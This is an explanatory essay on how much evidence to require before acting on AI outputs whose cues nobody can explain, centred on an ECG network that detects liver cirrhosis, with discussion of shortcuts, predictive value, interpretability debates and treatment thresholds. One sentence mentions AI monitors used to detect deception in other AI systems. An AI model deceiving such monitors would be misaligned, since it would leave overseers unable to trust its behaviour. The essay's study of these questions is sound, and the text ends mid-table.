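# When to act on an AI's perception that nobody can explain

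## What an unexplained cue is

Some AI systems detect things in medical scans, heart traces and scientific data that human experts cannot, and often nobody can explain how. The same can happen when engineers use one AI system to monitor the inner workings of another. Whoever receives such an output has to decide how much proof to ask for before acting on it.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually for ten seconds, through electrodes on the skin. Doctors order it to look for heart trouble, and no cardiologist can look at a trace and diagnose cirrhosis, the heavy scarring of the liver at the end stage of chronic liver disease. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2022), in *Development of the AI-Cirrhosis-ECG (ACE) Score*, trained a neural network to do it. They used ECGs taken from 5,212 patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the week before a liver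 transplant, and matched each patient by age and sex to about four people without liver disease. On traces from people outside the training data, the network correctly flagged 84.9% of those with cirrhosis and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the others. The researchers say the main limitation is that the ECG characteristics behind these classifications "are not known".

A *cue* is a pattern in the input that a system uses to reach its output. A *superhuman* cue lets an AI system detect what human experts cannot detect from the same input. A cue is *unexplained* when people do not know which features the system uses, or why those features correlate with what it predicts. The liver cue is both superhuman and unexplained, although Ahn and colleagues did not compare the network with cardiologists directly. Cardiologists already knew that cirrhosis tends to lengthen one interval of the heartbeat and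 weaken part of the signal, but these signs are too faint and variable for routine use. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews other networks used to look for structural, metabolic and systemic disease in the same ordinary trace.

Sometimes what looks like subtle perception relies on a simpler cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) recount a colleague's anecdote about rats that learned to run a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was odd because a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability vanished. The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise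 the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

The metal token is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts well in the data at hand but fails elsewhere because it reflects how that data was produced. Not every shortcut is unexplained, since anyone can explain the token once they know about it, and a cue that nobody can explain may be real. But while people cannot say what a cue is, they cannot rule out a shortcut just by looking.

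### Features, link and benefit

The term "black box", which people often use for systems like the liver network, conflates three unknowns: which features of the trace the network uses, why those features are associated with liver disease, and why acting on the output helps the patient.

An unexplained cue may be partly understood. Ahn and colleagues found that the network did just as well with two seconds of the trace as with ten, and inferred that it relies more on the shape of the waves than on the rhythm. This inference isn't certain, because two seconds still contain two or three heartbeats, enough to estimate the heart rate roughly. When they followed patients over time, the median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.08 more than five years before transplant to 0.76 around the operation, then fell to 0.18 within a year. Whatever the network detects therefore seems to recover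 along with the liver. These findings narrow the search considerably but don't identify the feature.

It is also possible to know the features and lack the link. Lopez Alcaraz, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *Electrocardiogram-based diagnosis of liver diseases*, gave a simpler kind of model only ten inputs: age, sex and eight standard ECG measurements. They then used Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to see which ones counted. Age came out on top. Among the ECG measurements the leader was QTc, which is roughly how long the heart's main chambers take to fire and reset, corrected for heart rate. So there is no mystery about what goes into this model or which inputs matter, yet its makers write that the physiological mechanisms are "not yet fully understood". (Age is not in the heart trace at all, so part of this model's success owes nothing to the ECG.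 Ahn and colleagues closed off that route by matching their patients and controls on age and sex.)

The philosopher Emily Sullivan describes the reverse situation in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One sorts photographs of moles into melanoma and harmless, another predicts future illnesses from patients' medical records, and a third guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They differ in *link uncertainty*, Sullivan's term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. Dermatologists have long tied the look of moles to melanoma, so the link there is strong even though nobody can follow the network's steps. The link is weaker for the medical-records model. It did poorly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy, and its makers suspected this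 was because nearly everyone is routinely screened for it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The link is weakest for the model that guesses sexual orientation.

Someone can identify the features and a plausible link and still be wrong about the benefit. In the 1980s doctors could see extra heartbeats on the ECGs of heart attack survivors and expected that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. A randomised trial in more than 1,700 patients found that the drugs raised mortality. Randomised trials can also show a benefit while the features remain obscure, which is why researchers run trials such as MASAI, a Swedish study of AI-supported breast screening.

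### Checking the cue and checking the verdict

When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot and judge it, even if the software found it first.

Something similar can happen with a cue that nobody was looking for. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides of bowel tumours to predict which patients would die of the disease. The features that doctors normally record, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then had a second network sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance, which accounted for 73–80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to a bad prognosis showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People who learned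 what to look for identified it with 87.0–95.5% accuracy. Pathologists working independently, without the network, found much the same pattern. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* connects the two findings and suggests fat metabolism and immune changes as a partial explanation. Other cues remain unknown despite researchers' efforts to find them, such as whatever lets a network predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, as MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* describes.

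A verdict can be easy to check even if the cue stays invisible, as with the liver network. *Detection of Undiagnosed Liver Cirrhosis via Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram (DULCE)*, by Olofson, Lennon and colleagues, describes a trial in which a positive ECG sends the clinician an email recommending a blood test for liver scarring, or imaging where the clinic has it. If the network is wrong about a patient, the follow-up test will usually show it. But this only covers the people the network flags, so someone would also have to test a sample of the others to find cases it missed.

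With the bowel-cancer model, by contrast, people can see the cue, which is tumour cells beside fat, but they can't check the prediction in time. It concerns survival over five years, and the doctor has to decide about chemotherapy soon after surgery. Acting on the prediction also makes it harder to check, because if a high-risk patient gets chemotherapy and lives, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false. The worst case is a system with a hidden cue and no second test, and some of the tools for detecting deception in AI systems may be like that.

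### What the accuracy figures mean

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. For the liver network they were 84.9% and 83.2%. A flagged patient will want to know how likely the flag is to be right. This probability is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on both figures and on the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is among the people tested.

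In Ahn and colleagues' data, one person in five had cirrhosis, because the researchers had put the groups together that way. Olofson and colleagues estimate that 2–5% of the general population have undetected advanced liver scarring. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at each of these rates.

| Out of 10,000 people | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 2% |
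|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Have it, flagged | 1,698 | 425 | 170 |
| Have it, missed | 302 | 75 | 30 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 1,344 | 1,596 | 1,646 |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 21% | 9% |

The network is identical in all three columns, but more than half of its flags are right in the first and fewer than one in ten in the last. Even that last figure may be too high, because the network learned from people ill enough to need a transplant and gave lower scores to patients at an earlier stage. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) reports that when the Mayo Clinic tried a retrained version in ordinary primary care, 4.4% of flagged patients were diagnosed with advanced liver disease within 180 days. Clinicians did not follow up every flag, so the true share was probably higher.

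Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. The liver network gives each trace a score between 0 and 1, and Ahn and colleagues counted scores of 0.17 or higher as positive. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarises performance over all cut-offs, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It is the probability that the system gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The liver network's AUROC was 0.908.

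A model can have a high AUROC even if almost all of its flags are wrong. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues tested their models on Korean hospital data, where the AUROC for one form of alcoholic cirrhosis was 0.88. Only 0.04% of the records had that diagnosis, and at the cut-off they report, about one flag in 500 would be correct.

AUROC also ignores *calibration*, which is whether the stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the people to whom it gives a 10% risk has the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking of patients stays the same, but a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.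 A model trained where one person in five is ill will also overstate the risk where one in fifty is, unless someone corrects it. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value makes a model useful by itself, and that even good discrimination and calibration together do not justify using it. To decide whether to use it, someone also has to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

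### Who sets the burden of proof

A *burden of proof* is the kind and amount of evidence that people require before a cue may change a decision. It determines whether anyone should act on a system's flags at all, unlike the cut-off, which determines which patients the system flags. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the burden should rise with the harm an error could do, requiring both stronger validation of the model against the outside world and a fuller view of how it draws its inferences.

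Several parties can set a burden, and they may disagree. In the liver trial each clinician set it, because Olofson and colleagues let them decide whether to order the follow-up test. A hospital sets its own burden when it chooses whether to switch a system on. In research the scientific community sets it, and Sullivan holds that each field's standards of evidence determine when a model's link to the world is good enough. An AI company that monitors its own models sets the burden itself, unless a law or an outside auditor does.

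The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out when software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that analyses an ECG or a medical image does not qualify, so the liver network would remain a device under FDA oversight. Software that does qualify must let the health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. To meet this condition, the FDA recommends supplying a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. This information mostly covers how developers built the software and how well it has performed. It does not explain how the software gets from one patient's data to its recommendation.

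## Is a good track record enough, or must the mechanism be known?

Most of the information the FDA recommends supplying is *track-record evidence*, meaning evidence that a system is right often enough in the setting where people will use it, however it works. *Mechanistic understanding* means knowing how the system computes its output and what in the world links the cue to the thing predicted. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a good enough track record makes up for a lack of that understanding.

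### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a much-discussed case for relying on the track record. He starts with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant causes almost completely and can calculate with them. London thinks people misunderstand medicine when they expect the same of doctors, and therefore of software that advises doctors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

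London also says that medical theories are often less trustworthy than the findings they are meant to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed it was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Many had expected vitamins to protect against cancer, but researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking them were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than the control group. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but raised mortality are another example.

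Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. When they adapt a treatment for someone unlike the patients in the trials, they draw on associations they may be unable to state. London therefore argues that an opaque network is less unusual in medicine than it seems, and that rejecting an accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance that patients gain something in return.

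The mastectomy and CARET cases show that a plausible theory can't replace a trial, but they don't show that a trial is enough without a theory. Aspirin and lithium come closer to showing that, but they are treatments, and doctors could see whether the patient's pain or mood improved. A flag from the liver network helps a patient only if someone then orders a further test, finds the disease and treats it.

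In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out another difference between aspirin and many algorithms. Aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas these algorithms change as they take in new data. Developers can prevent this by freezing a network before release, but the conditions in which it is used will still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has correctly learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The algorithm may then overstate the severity of cancers in that neighbourhood, leading some patients to have surgery they don't need. The error is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from a needless operation looks like a success.

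London's own requirements would catch some of these failures. Regulators should name the specific tasks for which a system has proved accurate, much as they name the conditions a drug may treat, and discourage all other uses. Developers should test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real patients, and look for the limits beyond which it stops working. Before adoption, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and auditing should continue afterwards.

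This is a demanding standard, and the liver network's headline figures, which come from transplant patients and matched controls, fall well short of it.

### Computational reliabilism

London relies on testing but gives no general theory of why a tested but opaque system justifies belief. Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer such a theory in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*

One argument against requiring a known mechanism is that any explanation of the mechanism must also be trusted. Suppose a hospital has an opaque algorithm that classifies skin cancers, and adds a second program to report which properties of a mole (size, shape, colour) led to each result. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the algorithm correctly. If the second program is also opaque, adding a third to explain it would raise the same problem again.

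The regress is a problem for *post-hoc explanations*, in which a separate method explains a model's output after the fact. It is much less of a problem for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short points score, because people don't have to trust a second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma call their own view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts an older idea in the theory of knowledge, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe a given dose is right because the system is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The formal statement compares two probabilities: the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if they come from a reliable system than if an unreliable one got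 its first results right by luck. Hardly anyone would deny that. The difficulty is to tell from the outside which kind of system one has, and for this they use four *reliability indicators*:

- **Verification and validation:** developers check the program's answers against known solutions and against experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers find out whether a result is an artefact of how they built the model.
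- **A history of implementations:** people look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma give most attention to expert knowledge, because medicine depends so heavily on it. But expert knowledge helps least when an AI detects a cue that humans can't perceive. Cardiologists know that cirrhosis affects the heartbeat, but they can't confirm the AI's finding by looking at a flagged trace.

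A later version, Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), groups the indicators under technical performance, scientific practice and the social processes by which a research community accepts a method. Durán describes reliability as a tendency to give true outputs, including in cases that haven't come up yet, which is "not merely a matter of track record".

Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just an effect of overfitting. This test can't rule out a shortcut, though, because if the two sets of photographs differed in some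 irrelevant way, shuffling would break that association too. Durán denies that the network's classification could justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is.

That verdict seems right, but it rests on background knowledge about faces and crime rather than on the network's record, which was excellent. This is the same kind of consideration that Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Under Durán's version of reliabilism, then, ignorance of a system's inner workings is easier to excuse than the lack of any credible link to the world. The liver network has a more credible link than the face network, because doctors already know that the disease affects the heart.

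### From a justified belief to a treatment

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have fallen ill. Even if the algorithm is reliable and both groups believe it completely, they still disagree about whether it is worse to overtreat or to undertreat.

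Véliz and colleagues doubt that belief and action can be separated so neatly. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have judgements built into it about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and if the algorithm is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find them. Even a diagnostic algorithm may reflect a view of what counts as a healthy body. Véliz and colleagues also argue that only randomised trials, not the reliability indicators, can reveal overtreatment of the kind in their factory example.

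Another complaint is that the indicators are too vague for black boxes. They were devised for computer simulations, which scientists usually build from equations they understand. Durán and Jongsma themselves had said that some indicators would need adjusting for medical AI and that others were missing. They had also described transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. Véliz and colleagues noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

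In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) restate that nobody needs to look inside the algorithm. They say the list of indicators has no fixed ranking and can be extended, for instance with a measure of how uncertain the system is about each output. Trust, on their view, comes in degrees and depends on which indicators a system satisfies. This makes the theory more flexible, but a hospital would still not know how many indicators are enough, or what to conclude when a system passes every laboratory test and then does badly in one clinic. It is also hard to say when a system has failed to satisfy the list if anyone can extend it.

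Durán has since extended the theory to doctors and AI systems working together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a team's record of outperforming both the human and the system alone as one indicator among several. They acknowledge that such a record proves little. It covers only cases where the correct answer is already known, so it doesn't establish whether a doctor should trust the output for the current patient. A good average can also hide bad results in a subgroup, and a team can outperform both of its members even when all three perform poorly.

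### The case for understanding

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond directly to London. They argue that a system's benefit to patients depends on how doctors use its outputs as well as on its accuracy. Doctors may misread, over-interpret or ignore an output, so the more accurate of two systems may do less good.

London could agree so far, having asked for trials on patients' outcomes. Opacity matters here because it is linked to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues report that this aversion is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and users who perceive the system as opaque. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque system catches 90 of 100 cases but doctors act on only half of its flags, while a readable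 one catches 80 and doctors act on three quarters. Doctors would then act on 45 cases with the opaque system and 60 with the readable one. Even if the doctors are merely prejudiced, a designer who wants patients to benefit has a reason to build the readable system.

How much this matters depends on what doctors have to do with the output. A suggestion to order a blood test, as in the liver trial, leaves much less to interpret than a proposal to operate. Opacity can also cause the opposite error, *automation complacency*, in which people overestimate a system's reliability and stop checking it. Véliz and colleagues warn of this and suggest that transparency might offer some protection. Studies have found mixed results on whether explanations help people rely on a system appropriately.

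Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. On this view, nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without showing that no interpretable model does as well. Rudin's claim is most convincing for data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, where simple models often match complex ones. It is harder to assess for a superhuman cue in a raw heart trace, because people may not yet have a name for the quantity that a simple model would need.

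In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) make a different argument, about how understanding a recommendation helps the doctor. In one of their cases, a doctor favours treatment X and the AI system recommends Y. The doctor can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. This gives her a reason to change her mind, and she will know about the disposition next time. They define *critical engagement* as assessing why a model made its recommendation and then deciding whether to revise one's own view.

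In a second case, the recommendation comes from a black box that is more accurate than doctors. The doctor can overrule it, which is probably worse for the patient, or defer to it without knowing where her own reasoning went wrong. Lim and colleagues think that deferring may somewhat compromise her integrity, because she acts against her own judgement, and that she cannot then fully account for the decision.

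Critics have objected that a model's real reasons may be useless to a doctor. Lim and colleagues discuss an example in which a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, largely because he plays badminton. They reply that badminton might stand for an active life, which the doctor could usefully discuss with Hal. That reply may be too generous, because anyone determined to make sense of an odd explanation usually can.

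They do see this danger in another proposal, to have a language model write plausible justifications for a black box's recommendations. They compare it to a doctor who hires a skilled orator to defend every decision, good or bad. A justification gives reasons why a decision would be right, but only an explanation of how the system reached it gives access to the reasoning that produced the track record.

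The dilemma is milder for a superhuman cue than for a disputed treatment, because the doctor couldn't assess the liver from the ECG herself and so gives up no judgement by accepting the flag. But she does have other evidence, and it is harder to weigh the flag against it without knowing what the network detects. Suppose the network relies on QTc, a heartbeat interval that cirrhosis tends to lengthen. Some common drugs lengthen it too, so a doctor who knew the network used QTc could discount the flag for a patient taking one of them. Otherwise, she couldn't tell whether the flag reflected cirrhosis or a side effect of the drug. Researchers could measure the network's accuracy in patients on those drugs, but they would think to do so only if they knew the network used QTc.

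### Whether a diagnostic cue needs a mechanism

Another argument for mechanisms comes from the study of how medicine establishes causes. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what others now call the Russo–Williamson thesis. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, states it, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally means establishing two things:

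1. The supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might produce the correlation.
2. Some mechanism explains the effect in terms of the cause and can account for the correlation.

The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, which usually ranks clinical studies well above evidence about mechanisms from other sources. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that the two kinds of evidence complement each other and neither is inferior.

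Williamson's reason is that correlations can arise in many ways. Two large studies found that the people who talked most on mobile phones were more likely to have certain cancers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not treat the link as causal. In 2002, there was limited direct evidence from humans that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later that evidence had hardly grown, but the evidence about the mechanism had become strong, and the agency accepted that the acid causes cancer.

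The thesis requires only that *some* mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details, so it is consistent with London's example of aspirin, whose mechanism doctors did not know. *What do we need to establish about a mechanism?* (2015) likewise argues that showing that a mechanism exists is often enough to rule out the other explanations of a correlation. Williamson adds that clinical studies alone can show that a mechanism exists, if there are enough good ones, they agree, the effect is large, and nothing else could account for it. He thinks these conditions are rarely met in practice.

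Not knowing a mechanism is different from having good reason to think none exists. Williamson describes a tongue-in-cheek trial from 2001 in which patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them, even though the prayers took place years after they had gone home. Science rules out such an effect, so even a well-run trial should not persuade anyone. There is no comparable reason to think the liver network lacks a mechanism.

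Strictly, though, the thesis does not apply to a diagnostic cue, because nobody claims that a pattern in a heart trace causes cirrhosis. Williamson's list of rival explanations includes reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, and confounding, where something else produces both. Either would defeat a causal claim, but a diagnosis can rest on either. If cirrhosis alters the heartbeat, the altered heartbeat is a good sign of cirrhosis. If alcohol damages both organs, the trace may still help, although less for patients whose liver disease has another origin. A chance correlation would undermine a diagnosis as much as a causal claim, and so would a difference in how the hospital recorded the two groups, at least once the network is used elsewhere.

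*Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine* (Russo and Williamson, 2010) links diagnosis more closely to causation by arguing that causal claims indicate which inferences, including diagnoses and prognoses, are appropriate. But it doesn't follow that every sound diagnosis needs an established causal claim behind it.

The thesis does apply to acting on the network's flag, because "Screening with this network improves patients' health" is a causal claim. The mechanism that claim needs runs from the flag to a blood test, then to a diagnosis and treatment. People understand each of those steps even if they can't explain how the network works. The case for acting on an unexplained cue can therefore have both correlation and mechanism.

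This works because the blood test checks the flag before anyone is treated. The bowel-cancer model has no such check. If doctors give chemotherapy to the patients it marks as high-risk, they assume that chemotherapy helps those patients in particular, which depends on what the model has detected. Some tumours may be dangerous for reasons that chemotherapy doesn't affect. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision. One model correctly ranked asthmatic patients as less likely to die of pneumonia, but their risk was lower because hospitals were giving them intensive care, so sending them home on the basis of that ranking would have been dangerous. Either knowledge of the mechanism or a trial of the treatment in flagged patients could show whether the treatment helps them.

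Knowing the mechanism still matters when a cue is used in a new setting. Williamson describes d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have. Because researchers knew this, they did not extend the finding to humans. Nobody can make that comparison for an unexplained cue, so a hospital with different patients or machines has little evidence that the network will work there until it tests the network itself. That is practical where a second test exists, as for the liver, but it would take years for a five-year survival prediction.

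### What patients are owed

Durán and Jongsma argue that opacity threatens patients' autonomy less than a system that offers a single treatment and leaves nobody room to refuse it. They want the system to rank several suitable options, and the doctor or the software to explain the risks and side effects, so that patients can choose according to their own values. The doctor would have to explain what the options mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm works. They point out that doctors are already accountable for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand the machines.

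The scanner comparison is imperfect because a doctor can consult someone who understands how an MRI machine works, while an unexplained cue has no such expert. It would be more honest to tell patients flagged by the liver network that nobody knows what it has picked up. The doctor could also tell them how often such flags are right for people like them and what the follow-up test involves. That seems enough for them to decide whether to have a blood test.

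A good track record would not be enough for the chemotherapy recommendation that worries Véliz and colleagues, because the patient also needs to know what the system was optimised for. Developers could disclose part of this without explaining how the network works, for example by saying whether they trained it to maximise years of survival or something closer to quality of life. But they may not know every value judgement contained in the data.

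Explanations matter most when treating one patient means refusing another, because the patient refused has a complaint that someone sent for a blood test does not. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises an argument by Babic and colleagues about predicting kidney failure when there are more patients than dialysis machines. Although they think that linking explanations to accountability may be a "red herring", they would use an interpretable model from the outset in this case, accepting lower accuracy if necessary, so that the procedure is fair.

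Hatherley and colleagues report that citizens' juries were less inclined to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields, although this finding supports London's case for putting accuracy first. It is some evidence of what people want as patients, but it doesn't establish what a particular patient is entitled to be told.

### What each side concedes

London calls a *blanket* preference for simple models a prejudice. This criticism doesn't rule out choosing a simple model when it benefits patients, and London accepts that explanations can justify trust in fields where the causes are well understood. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly objects to demands for *full* transparency because all empirical science carries some risk of error. This is not an argument against partial understanding.

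Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems, and they think the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them. Lim and colleagues say that critical engagement gives a reason to prefer transparent AI, but that other considerations, such as greater accuracy or the need for speed in an emergency, can outweigh it. They also admit that it may be impossible to explain the models most worth using in a way that is both faithful and intelligible.

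London and Rudin still disagree about who has to make the case when an interpretable model is slightly less accurate than an opaque one. London would require defenders of the interpretable model to show what patients gain from it, while Rudin would require defenders of the opaque model to show that no interpretable model does as well.

Williamson sets the strictest standard for calling a causal claim established, but he allows that it may be right to act on an unestablished claim as a precaution if acting has little downside or failing to treat could do great harm.

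## Setting the burden of proof for a particular decision

A precautionary blood test is easier to defend than a precautionary operation. So people need to name the action a flag will trigger before they test a cue. A high score from the liver network could lead a doctor to order a further test, move a patient up the queue for a scan, or start a drug. A low score could lead a clinic to skip a test it would otherwise do.

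If a wrong flag leads to a blood test, the patient has a little blood taken and may lose some sleep. A wrong flag that moves someone up a queue doesn't harm that patient, but other people wait longer and never find out why. A doctor can stop a course of tablets but can't reverse an operation. Errors in withholding care are hard to notice because nobody tests the people the system has ruled out, so withholding care may look milder than it is.

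A second test between the network's flag and the treatment protects patients only if doctors wait for the result and the test doesn't tend to fail on the same patients as the network.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor justify what evidence to require based on the claim being made, how severe errors are and how they are distributed, whether people can reverse them, and what the alternatives are. Where feasible, the assessor should do this before testing starts, because afterward they may be tempted to accept whatever evidence the tests produced. Under this proposal, the developer supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, while the hospital has to show that this evidence applies to its own patients and justify how it uses the outputs.

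### The treatment threshold

Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want near-certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two cases as examples of how doctors weigh harm against benefit. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed this trade-off as a formula in 1975.

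Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat and no further test is available. Let B be how much better off a sick person is with the treatment than without it, and H how much worse off a healthy person is with it than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If treating a sick person does three times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 25%. If the good is 24 times the harm, the threshold is 4%.

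NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends urgent referral, or an urgent investigation such as a brain scan, when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. Few recommendations in its previous guideline on suspected cancer used a figure below 5%, and the guideline group lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis. The group chose 3% by discussion rather than by formula, but the figure implies that the benefit of one justified referral equals the harm of about 32 needless ones. The threshold doesn't apply to tests that family doctors can readily order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays.

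The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that gave clinicians in South Africa imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a hospital patient in unstable condition, the clinicians' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4%. For a stable patient it was 79.6%, presumably because there was time to wait and see.

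Pauker and Kassirer extended the method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) to cases where a further test is available. There are then two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should do nothing, above the upper one she should treat without testing, and in between she should test and follow the result. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, the lower threshold is

(1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B].

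Suppose a treatment is justified when the chance of disease is above 25%, and a blood test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (all invented figures). Ignoring the expense and bother of the test, the lower threshold, above which testing is better than doing nothing, is 1.8%. The upper threshold, above which it is better to treat without testing, is 76%. If the expense and bother amount to 6% of the harm of a needless treatment, the lower threshold rises to 4%. So a flag that leaves a patient with a 10% chance of disease is too weak to justify treatment, but strong enough to justify the blood test.

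The original formula doesn't fit every decision. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that it counts the same thing twice when the "disease" is the very event that the treatment is supposed to prevent. The bowel-cancer model is a case of this, since it predicts death from the disease and doctors give chemotherapy to prevent that death. For such cases Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different rule: treat when the risk without treatment exceeds the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. If chemotherapy seriously harmed 5% of patients and prevented a fifth of deaths, the threshold would be 25% for a patient who thought the harm as bad as dying, and 12.5% for one who thought it half as bad. (Again, these are invented figures.)

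The rule assumes that chemotherapy prevents the same proportion of deaths at every level of risk. This is doubtful for the bowel-cancer model because the model may pick out tumours that chemotherapy doesn't affect.

### Adding doubt about the cue

These thresholds concern the probability that a flagged patient is ill. With an unexplained cue, it is also uncertain whether the cue works at all where people plan to use it.

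Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of flagged people are ill if the cue holds. If it is worthless, flagged people are no more likely to be ill than anyone else, and 2% of them are. Let c be the decision-maker's confidence that the cue holds. The probability that a flagged person is ill is then

10% × c + 2% × (1 − c) = 2% + 8% × c.

A blood test with a threshold of 4% is justified once c passes 25%, so the clinic can be right to order it even if it thinks the cue is probably worthless. A treatment with a threshold of 25% isn't justified at any level of confidence, because even at full confidence only 10% of flagged people are ill.

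| Confidence that the cue holds | Chance that a flagged person is ill | Blood test (threshold 4%) | Treatment (threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | No | No |
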